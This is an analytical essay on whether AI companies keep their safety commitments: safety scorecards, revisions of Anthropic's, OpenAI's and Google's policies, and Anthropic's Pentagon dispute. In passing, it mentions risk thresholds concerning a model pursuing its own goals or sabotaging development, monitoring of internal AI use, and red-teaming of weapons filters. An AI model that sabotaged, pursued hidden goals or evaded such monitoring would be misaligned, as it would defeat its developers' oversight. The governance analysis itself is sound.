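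The companies did worst on protecting their *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment, and its results section gives 22.9%. The higher figure includes three points that the scorers gave Palantir by default because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three available points. Ten companies, including Meta and Nvidia, earned none.

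Default points also explain most of the best result, an average of 92% for labelling AI-made images and sound. Companies got full marks if their main models produced neither. Seven of Palantir's 14 points were for commitments that did not apply to it. Without those indicators, its score would have been 30% instead of 47%.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Companies could earn two points for membership, but that accounts for only about 7 of the 34 percentage points between the groups. Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored much higher than those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suggest that the July signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, this is the selection problem that Downs and colleagues described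 for treaties.

### The AI Safety Index

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from public documents, news reports, safety tests and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. Each expert read the evidence for the areas they knew best and gave each company one grade per area, from A+ to F. The institute averaged these grades, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0.

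| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
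| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

This was the fourth edition, and the Future of Life Institute had not published a fifth by early December 2026. A similarly named scorecard from that month, described in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, and doesn't examine what the companies promised.

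Letter grades can make small changes between editions look larger than they are. OpenAI scored 2.31 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, and 2.28 the following July. The July table lowers its grade from C+ to C, though the text of the same edition still gives it a C+. xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is too large to dismiss. Reviewers cited reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people, including minors. But xAI had also stopped answering the survey, and the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use, so the fall doesn't reflect only a change in conduct.

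The institute concluded that safety rhetoric "outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, so stated commitments are an unreliable guide to what companies do. Much of its evidence concerns politics. Reviewers wrote that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, had changed its position on an Illinois bill within a month, and had links to Leading the Future, a political fundraising group. They found Google largely uncooperative on policy, in contrast to the public warnings of Demis Hassabis, chief executive of its subsidiary Google DeepMind. They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pledges to pause development.

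Lobbying is good evidence of the values a company acts on, because safety laws can cost it money and it has to decide whether to support them anyway. Opposition to one bill is weaker evidence, since someone who cares about safety may think the bill is badly drafted. The contrast at Google may show only that Hassabis and the company's lobbyists want different things. A long record of opposing nearly every binding rule while calling for regulation in general would be much harder to reconcile with a sincere concern for safety.

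### Disputes over the index

The institute is not a neutral grader. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said on publication that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff". The indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe.

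The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and excluded anyone with a conflict of interest. It also publishes the evidence they saw, so a sceptic can regrade the companies. The two questionable indicators are among ten in the information-sharing area. If reviewers weighted all ten equally, these two would determine a thirtieth of the overall score. That is enough to possibly reverse the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but not to close the gap between Anthropic and Meta. An alarmed panel probably gives every company lower grades than a relaxed one would, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the grades.

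Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and adapt. Its customers can add the safety controls they need, and the company argued that it is also dangerous for a few companies to decide privately what is safe for everyone. The complaint is fair for some indicators. One measures whether a company stops customers from retraining the model to remove its safeguards, which is very hard to prevent once they have the weights. But Mistral could publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy whether or not its models are open, and it had published neither.

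Openness can also help a company's score. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures how much developers disclose. The five open-weight developers did better than the eight closed ones in every area. Mistral earned none of the index's points for basic information about its model.

Wang and colleagues and the institute's reviewers often had to score companies that had published nothing on the practice being assessed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company might protect its model weights well and not say so, partly because describing the defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company had disclosed enough to earn each of the points for weight security, so the others could probably reveal more without harm.

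Treating silence as unknown gives a fairer picture. Adobe earned 11 of the 30 points. For nine others, the scorers found something relevant but judged it insufficient, and for the remaining ten they found nothing. If Adobe was quietly doing all ten, it would have met 21 indicators, so its score could be anywhere from 37% to 70%, even if every other mark is right. Giving 0 for silence makes more sense when the aim is to measure disclosure. In Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, for example, the company rightly got 0 for transparency about any web crawler used to collect training data, because it gave no details.

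Reviewers of the AI Safety Index also decide how much weight to give each indicator. Suppose a company has a whistleblowing policy that deserves a B (3 points) but has punished people who used it, which deserves an F (0 points). A reviewer who gives the policy 80% of the weight would award 2.4 points, and one who gives it 20% would award 0.6. The institute wants reviewers to be free to emphasise what they consider critical, but admits that this makes the grades less consistent. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how far the reviewers agreed.

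Choosing fixed weights also requires judgement. The White House study weights every indicator equally, so the commitment on public reporting, which has seven indicators, counts three and a half times as much as the one on outside reports of flaws, which has two. Weighting the eight commitments equally instead would lower the average from 53% to 49% and put Microsoft ahead of Google.

### Disclosure as a stand-in for conduct

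A scorecard based on public documents measures conduct only as far as those documents reflect it. Wang and colleagues write that "companies themselves control their scores" by choosing what to publish. They consider this fair because any company can improve its score by disclosing more. But a company could also improve its score by publishing better-written documents, without changing its conduct.

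EleutherAI, a research group that develops open models, made this criticism of an earlier edition of the Stanford index. It objected that OpenAI's GPT-4 had received half the points in two areas, the model and how OpenAI built it, although the company had revealed nothing significant about its methods. EleutherAI argued that the index rewarded long documents that were more useful for marketing than for research.

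Scorers can also give credit for a good act while ignoring a worse one. In the White House study, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations. Wang and colleagues note that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation, but for consistency they gave credit for helpful steps even if the company also did something that undermined them. They also question whether such vague commitments mean much.

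The AI Safety Index goes further by comparing some policies with what happened under them. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well on quality, but reviewers lowered its grade because the company had enforced an agreement that barred someone from criticising it. The reviewers criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba for similar gaps between policy and record. Comparing the two is much closer to a test of enacted values, although it depends on someone having made the incident public. Some reviewers gave Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral a little credit for having no reported cases of retaliation, but a company with no known whistleblowing channel may have no reported cases because nobody dared to complain.

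A company can also lose marks for being candid. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside testing related to its internal use of a model. It said the testers finished only after a period of broad internal use, too late for their results to affect the decision to begin that use. Reviewers criticised the delay. Competitors may have done the same or worse without disclosing it.

Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies, and that the number of replies "shows that they care". Companies may well care about their grades, and answering the survey is one of the graded indicators, so a company that wanted only a better grade would answer it too.

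### Which points were costly to earn

Even a perfectly accurate score would not show whether a commitment was easy to keep or covered something the company already planned to do. Wang and colleagues searched for company actions from the start of 2023, but no company signed before July of that year. OpenAI earned a point for its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws, but it had launched the programme in April 2023, three months before making the commitment.

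The scorecard would be more informative if it separated conflict cases from the rest. The last column below is a rough judgement that the researchers did not make.

| Indicator in the White House study | Companies that earned the point | Does it conflict with commercial interest? |
|---|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 of 16 | No. This is advertising. |
| Join a forum on safety standards | 16 of 16 | Hardly. Membership of one government-backed consortium was enough. |
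| Include AI systems in a bug bounty programme | 7 of 16 | Slightly. Rewards cost money, but the company learns about flaws before they do damage. |
| Publish safety test results | 5 of 16 | Only if the results are bad. |
| Watch for staff who might steal model weights | 1 of 16, plus Palantir by default | Partly. The controls slow people down, but they protect valuable property. |
| Share unpublished information about risks with government | 2 of 16 | Often. Officials may respond with delays or new rules. |
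| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 of 16 | Yes, whenever a team blocks something profitable. |

Every company earned the two points that required almost no sacrifice. Wang and colleagues note that market forces clearly encourage companies to report what their models can do, so companies had a reason to do this even without a commitment.

Few companies earned the points for actions that might have gone against their interests. One would expect this if the commitments had little influence when they conflicted with profit. But companies have more reason to keep quiet about security and private talks with officials than about their models' abilities, so they may have missed some points only because they did not disclose what they did.

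Earning one of the harder points doesn't prove that a company made a sacrifice either. Google and Inflection passed the last indicator because of how they described their teams' role and authority. Each company would have received the same point if its team had never objected to a profitable product, or had lost every time it did. A more demanding indicator would count how many decisions changed after a challenge, the measure Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer, and add what the company expected each change to cost. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish regular reports on their commitments, partly to clarify whether the commitments changed what they did. A company could begin by listing what it was already doing when it signed.

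## Changing a commitment when it becomes costly

A company can get full marks on a scorecard by rewriting its promises before they apply. In a hypothetical case, a developer promises in 2024 not to release any model that passes a certain danger test until it has strong protection against theft. In March 2026 its engineers expect the next model to pass the test, but the protection isn't ready. In April the company amends its policy to require only a published assessment of the danger. In May the model passes the test, and the company publishes its assessment and releases the model. An auditor who compares the release with the policy in force that month will find no breach.

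To catch this, the auditor needs a dated copy of the 2024 policy and has to work out what it would have required in May. If the old rule would have stopped the release, the amendment was itself a conflict case, and the company resolved it in favour of releasing. The company may still have been right, because people who write rules years ahead for a fast-changing technology will get some wrong, and following a mistaken rule can do harm.

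### Following promises to their end date

Corporate emissions targets usually have a deadline, so researchers can check how often they disappear. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu, 2025) examines 1,041 companies whose targets were due in 2020. Of these, 633 met their target and 88 missed it. The other 320 stopped reporting on it, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they had met it.

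Counting only the reported results gives a success rate of 88% (633 of 721). Among all the companies that made a promise, the rate could be anywhere from 61% to 92%, depending on what happened at the 320 with no reported result. A researcher can see this only by starting from the original list of promises. Some targets may be missing for innocent reasons, such as a merger or a switch to a stricter target, so each one needs its own check.

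Jiang and colleagues also found that after companies announced their targets, press coverage became more favourable and their environmental ratings rose. When companies missed their targets, the researchers found no significant change in share prices, press coverage or ratings, and the media reported on only three of the 88 failures. A company could therefore benefit from a promise years before anyone could check whether it had been kept, and lose almost nothing if it failed.

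AI companies' safety promises are harder to track because most take effect when some condition is met, rather than having a deadline. Outsiders don't know in advance when to check, and the company usually decides whether the condition has been met.

### Learning or retreat

Six questions help to tell whether a company changed a promise because it had learned something or because the promise had become expensive.

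| Question | Suggests learning | Suggests retreat |
|---|---|---|
| When did the change come? | Well before the trigger, or after the company had followed the rule | Shortly before the rule would have stopped something |
| In which direction? | Some rules became tighter and others looser | Nearly every change permits more |
| Were the reasons foreseeable when the company made the promise? | No, they rest on new evidence | Yes, they were costs or rivals it already knew about |
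| Who approved it? | Someone with nothing to gain | The managers whom the rule restrained |
| Did the company tell people who had relied on the promise? | Yes, early and plainly | It replaced the text without comment |
| What replaced it? | Another rule that could stop the same decision | A report, a plan or an aspiration |

No single answer is decisive. The timing of a change can mislead, for instance, because a company learns most about a rule when it has to apply it. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished a set of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline. It also extended the interval to six months, on the grounds that rushing made the tests worse. The change was convenient, but the reason is believable, and Anthropic reported the missed deadline itself.

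### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

In a much bigger case, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. Anthropic dropped this promise on 24 February 2026, the month of its dispute with the Pentagon. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead contains two lists of safeguards. Anthropic plans to carry out the first whatever its competitors do. The second is a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry, and the company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Protecting model weights against hackers who work for a major state is now on the second list.

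The old promise was weaker than it sounded. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points to an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 the clause let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", but from 2024 it applied whenever a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many readers still thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

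The timing looks bad for Anthropic. On 10 February it judged that its newest model had not reached a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Reaching the threshold would have required the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, in version 3.0, Anthropic removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. The change saved Anthropic little work in this case, because it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

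An earlier revision came even closer to the date the commitment took effect. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing its first model under ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, part of a set of safeguards for models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that theft by a few employees would barely affect it. That is plausible, but it was just as true when Anthropic wrote the standard.

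Nearly all the changes in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy loosen the limits on what the company may build or release. It is hard to think of a release that the old policy allowed and the new one forbids, except where every competitor has strong safeguards and Anthropic does not. The company kept its existing safeguards but loosened its future obligations, which would have been the hardest to meet.

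Some of Anthropic's reasons for changing its commitment were new in 2026. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the tests no longer showed that a model was safe, but they didn't show that it was dangerous either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Competition was not a new reason, since the 2023 footnote already allowed for reckless rivals. Anthropic had also recognised from the start that one company might be unable to provide the later safeguards alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by then. Since its promise depended on this hope, Anthropic should have stated the condition more prominently than in a footnote.

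Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. So the two people who decide whether a model's safeguards are adequate also propose changes to the standard they apply. The Trust can replace directors, but it can't veto an amendment.

Anthropic did better on openness. It published its reasons on the day the new policy took effect and kept the old versions online, so anyone can compare them. But it promises to publish changes only by their effective date, which leaves people who relied on the old terms, including some of its own staff, no time to object. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice. Anyone who had turned down another job because of the pause promise probably could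 not get that job back in February 2026.

In place of the promise, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it is going ahead. It must also obtain an outside review if it withholds important parts of a report about a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that the company describes as "not hard commitments". These measures give outsiders more information, but none would stop a release by itself.

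Taken together, the answers suggest a retreat on pausing, combined with some real learning about how hard it is to measure danger.

### The argument over pausing alone

Anthropic's main defence is that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research, which could make the world less safe. For this to be right, competitors must be close behind, they must be less careful, and Anthropic's position as a leading developer must do more good than harm. All of this may be true, but almost any leading company could use the same argument against almost any burdensome rule, so an outsider can't learn from it what Anthropic would give up to keep a commitment. The company also acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

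A better argument is that such a promise discourages honesty. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold might force a pause, managers have a strong reason not to admit it. Williams and Freund thought that if Anthropic had left the promise in place and then used the escape clause, it would have been tempted to argue that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot. They disliked the rewrite at first but came to prefer it to a promise that the company would not keep.

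The old policy also had some effect while it was in force. Anthropic says the need to meet the ASL-3 standard pushed it to build better filters for dangerous requests about biological and chemical weapons. This is the company's own account, and it might have built the filters anyway. However, it published the requirement before it had the filters, and other developers later introduced similar ones.

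Critics object that Anthropic had already benefited from the trust its promise earned. The promise helped it to recruit staff, 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on those frameworks. Anthropic had these benefits for more than two years, then changed the terms before it had to make the main sacrifice the promise required. Williams and Freund add that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, whereas a report that calls the risk unacceptable but still defends a release would attract much less attention. The reviewers for the AI Safety Index also criticised Anthropic and three other companies for weakening their pause pledges.

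By February 2026, a company that sincerely meant to pause could have had the same public record as one that never intended to. Internal documents could help distinguish them. If executives had estimated the cost of a pause or planned what staff would do during one, the promise was probably influencing their thinking.

### The appendix on competitors

Version 3.0 still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. An appendix describes three situations:

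- *Anthropic is clearly ahead.* If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- *Every competitor is careful.* If there is strong evidence that all developers of such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match their overall level of safety, and delay until it does.
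- *A competitor has a better safeguard.* If Anthropic could adopt it at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

"We will if you will" promises can be useful because they give a competitor that wants to slow down some assurance that it won't be alone. However, the appendix doesn't promise a delay when competitors are close behind and one of them is careless, which is the situation Anthropic considers likely. A single careless developer cancels the promise to match the careful ones. Anthropic itself also judges the evidence, and it may know little about its competitors' unreleased models.

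### What happened after version 3.0

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the changes:

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarified the threshold for automated AI research and stated that Anthropic may pause even when no rule requires it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
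| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Revised the AI research threshold again and reduced the number of staff guaranteed an unredacted Risk Report |

These changes were more mixed than those in February. The Trust gained powers that could matter. But in version 3.0 Anthropic had promised unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular security clearance, and in version 3.4 it guarantees them to only 200 employees, with a lightly redacted version for the rest. Anthropic said it needed to protect sensitive information as it grew. The line about pausing is also weak, since the company promises only that it "would strongly consider" doing so. According to Anthropic, version 3.4 was still in force on 2 December.

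The new reporting has already produced a useful disagreement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined a private version of Anthropic's August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic could remove confidential material from the review, but METR was free to disclose any removals.

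The wording of the threshold matters because the figures were so close to it. It requires AI progress to reach double its earlier pace, for reasons that plausibly include automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR used the private report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 times, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. Anthropic had revised the definition only a week before 15 July, so that the threshold would not be met if the overall pace was constant or slowing, even if AI tools made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been.

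On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold after all, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner found the statement in an amended stock market filing, but found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic could have kept disputing the definition to avoid its own rules, so the admission supports its claim that the new policy makes it easier to be honest. But the admission also brought far fewer obligations than it would have under the old policy, which would have required Anthropic to protect a model at the equivalent threshold against state-backed thieves, stop, or use the escape clause. The new policy requires security research, closer monitoring of the company's own development work, and reports with outside review.

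Later that month, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve alignment and better protect the weights, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The old promise might have required a similar delay, but Anthropic chose the length of this one and can end it when it likes. Its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, so investors don't seem to have expected a large loss, though other news about the company may have contributed to the rise. Shortly before the delay, people protested outside Anthropic's offices and a coalition of critics said publicly that it was not a safe AI lab. The delay is some evidence that Anthropic will slow down without a binding rule, but concern for its reputation could also explain it.

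Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposed a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait. As in version 3.0, it recommends more for the industry than it promises to do alone.

Some goals on the Frontier Safety Roadmap are easier to follow because they have dates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal to find ways round its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. The target date was 1 January 2027. Anthropic reported on 19 October 2026 that it had completed the goal on 6 October. It assessed the result itself but archived the original wording, so an outsider can check whether it made the goal easier along the way.

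### OpenAI's clause on risky rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

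OpenAI wrote this exception before needing it, which is better than inventing one when a launch depends on it. The conditions are also specific enough for an auditor to check at least whether OpenAI made the public announcement. The other conditions may be easy to meet. Suppose safeguards could be rated from 0 to 10, and OpenAI's were at 8 when a rival released a similar model with safeguards at 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the rival. It could also argue that it had added little risk, because anyone who wanted a dangerous model could already use the rival's.

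The clause resembles Anthropic's old footnote more than its new appendix. OpenAI starts from its full requirements and must announce it if it lowers them. Under version 3.0, Anthropic starts from a lower level and raises it only if competitors are careful or far behind. Outsiders can more easily notice a company removing a safeguard than failing to add one, so OpenAI's arrangement is easier to monitor, provided OpenAI makes the announcement.

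### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract and published a set of AI principles, which listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 it published new principles that dropped the whole list.

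The executives who announced the change cited global competition for AI leadership and the need for democracies to support national security. Competition between states had grown since 2018, but Google already knew the case for military work, because it had made the pledge in response to a dispute over that work. The new principles commit Google to human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Many weapons are lawful, so this rules out far less than the old list did. The staff who protested in 2018 were among those who had relied on the pledge, and the announcement did little to explain to them why Google had dropped it.

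Google's principles may still have changed some decisions while the list was in force. In October 2018 the company withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some government certifications the contract required, so it might not have won anyway.

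## A refused contract and a cancelled release at AI companies

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in early 2026 is a better test of a stated value than Google's withdrawal in 2018, because Anthropic was already a Pentagon supplier and the lawsuits that followed made many of the emails public. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to cancel a model called GPT-6.1 Astra left much less evidence. An outsider can check both decisions against the four criteria: whether the company declared the value first, whether the value ruled out an available option, whether it conflicted with commercial interest, and whether evidence from the time links the value to the decision.

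### The Pentagon's demand

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and attacks it without a human decision.

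That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, covers events up to August. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* follows a second lawsuit into November.

| Date | Event |
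|---|---|
| 4 December 2025 | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael begin three months of emails about the terms. |
| 9 January 2026 | Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth orders that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. |
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses. |
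| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with it. |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems. |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington, D.C. |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocks the government's measures. |
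| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington declines to suspend a designation that Hegseth made under a second law. |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims. |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the designation under the second law by two votes to one. |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case. |

The two courts applied different laws, so Anthropic has won one case and is losing the other. Lin struck down the government-wide ban, but the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own supply chain. The Washington case was still open in November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it up.

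### What Anthropic refused, and what its rivals accepted

Anthropic easily meets the first criterion. Both limits were in its terms for military users long before the ultimatum, and for most of that time they did the company no harm. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret security clearance while the limits were in force. In January 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but that is weaker evidence because the negotiations were already under way.

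On the second criterion, Anthropic could have signed, as its rivals did. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours after Trump and Hegseth acted. According to *When the Court Said Orwellian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" and Elon Musk's company xAI agreed unconditionally. Hegseth had told Anthropic on 24 February that many other vendors had never raised its concerns.

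How similar companies responded to the same demand is a reasonable guide to what Anthropic would have done without its two limits. OpenAI is an imperfect comparison, though, because it maintained that its deal had better safeguards than Anthropic's. Amodei called those safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to staff that later leaked. If OpenAI's contract does prevent both uses by some other means, then the two companies disagreed about how to prevent them, and Anthropic's refusal ruled out less than it seems to have.

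During the talks, Anthropic also agreed to remove most of its other restrictions. In a statement for the lawsuit, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told a December meeting that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two limits. That would make the limit less absolute than Amodei's public statements suggested, although Michael was defending the sanctions in his statement.

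### What the refusal cost

The contract itself was a small loss, about half of one percent of Anthropic's annual revenue. Spread over two years, its $200 million comes to $100 million a year, and in early March the company was on track for annual revenue of almost $20 billion. The Pentagon later cancelled its contracts with the company, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026).

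Hegseth's threat increased what Anthropic stood to lose. Anthropic told Lin that if all the sanctions stood, they would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A loss of $3 billion, for example, would have been about 15% of annual revenue at the March rate. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the designation, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

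But Anthropic made this forecast after it had refused, to convince a judge that the sanctions were doing serious harm. The judges in Washington saw only "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Amodei, who had customers to reassure, wrote on 5 March that the law was too narrow to affect business unrelated to Pentagon contracts. His statement is compatible with the forecast, because the forecast assumed that Hegseth's much broader ban on contractors would also survive.

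Anthropic's later revenue was far larger than the predicted loss. It took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), and the growth rates in that article imply about $33 billion for the first nine months. But the test depends on the loss that managers expected on 26 February, before they knew how the courts would rule or how fast the business would grow, so the later revenue can't show that the refusal cost little. Nor does it show that the forecast was wrong, since Lin had blocked most of the sanctions within a month.

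Anthropic's managers probably expected a loss between the two figures. Hegseth had made two contradictory threats. He might ban Anthropic as a danger to national security, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions because it was essential to national security. The second would presumably have cost Anthropic no revenue. The managers may also have thought they would win in court. If they saw a one-in-three chance of losing $3 billion, the expected loss was $1 billion, still ten times the yearly value of the contract.

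The courts disagree about what the government was punishing, which affects how much of Anthropic's loss can be attributed to its refusal. Lin found that the government was retaliating against Anthropic's public criticism and had not shown that it would have imposed the sanctions for the refusal alone. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic would not accept a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. If Lin is right, a company that refused quietly might have lost only the contract, and most of the risk came from arguing in public. However, at the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth had tied the designation to the refusal, not to the publicity, so Amodei had to assume that refusing would lead to the designation.

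### Other reasons to refuse

Evidence in the court record suggests that refusing the contract hurt Anthropic's business, at least in the short run, since the customers and investors who got in touch were frightened. But signing might have damaged its reputation, because Anthropic sells itself as the careful AI company, and some customers surely admired the refusal.

The need to recruit and keep staff is a more plausible explanation. Skilled researchers are scarce, many of Anthropic's joined because of its reputation for responsible practice, and some might have left if it had signed. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, so people outside the company shared the concern. But this also weakens the explanation, because OpenAI needed to keep similar employees and signed anyway. The pressure was probably stronger at Anthropic, whose staff had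 chosen it partly for its values. If so, the value still affected the decision through the employees who held it, even if the executives only wanted to avoid resignations.

Fear of lawsuits explains little of the refusal, because the Pentagon was asking only for lawful uses and nothing in the emails Lin describes suggests that Amodei was worried about liability.

Doubts about reliability explain much more. Anthropic thought that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and a company with no moral view of such weapons might refuse for that reason alone. In an email on 15 January, Amodei told Michael that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave. Later, in court, the company said that dropping them would "contradict our deeply held values". Amodei was trying to persuade a Pentagon official and Anthropic's lawyers a judge, so neither statement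 is a neutral account of the company's motives.

However, the Pentagon was willing to accept the risk of failure, so a company worried only about a defective product could have taken the money, put its doubts in writing and left the decision to the customer. On surveillance, Anthropic privately told the Pentagon that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". It was objecting mainly to something that would work and might well be legal, which is hard to explain as concern about product quality. The limit on surveillance is therefore better evidence of a value than the limit on weapons, which Anthropic might drop once its models become reliable enough.

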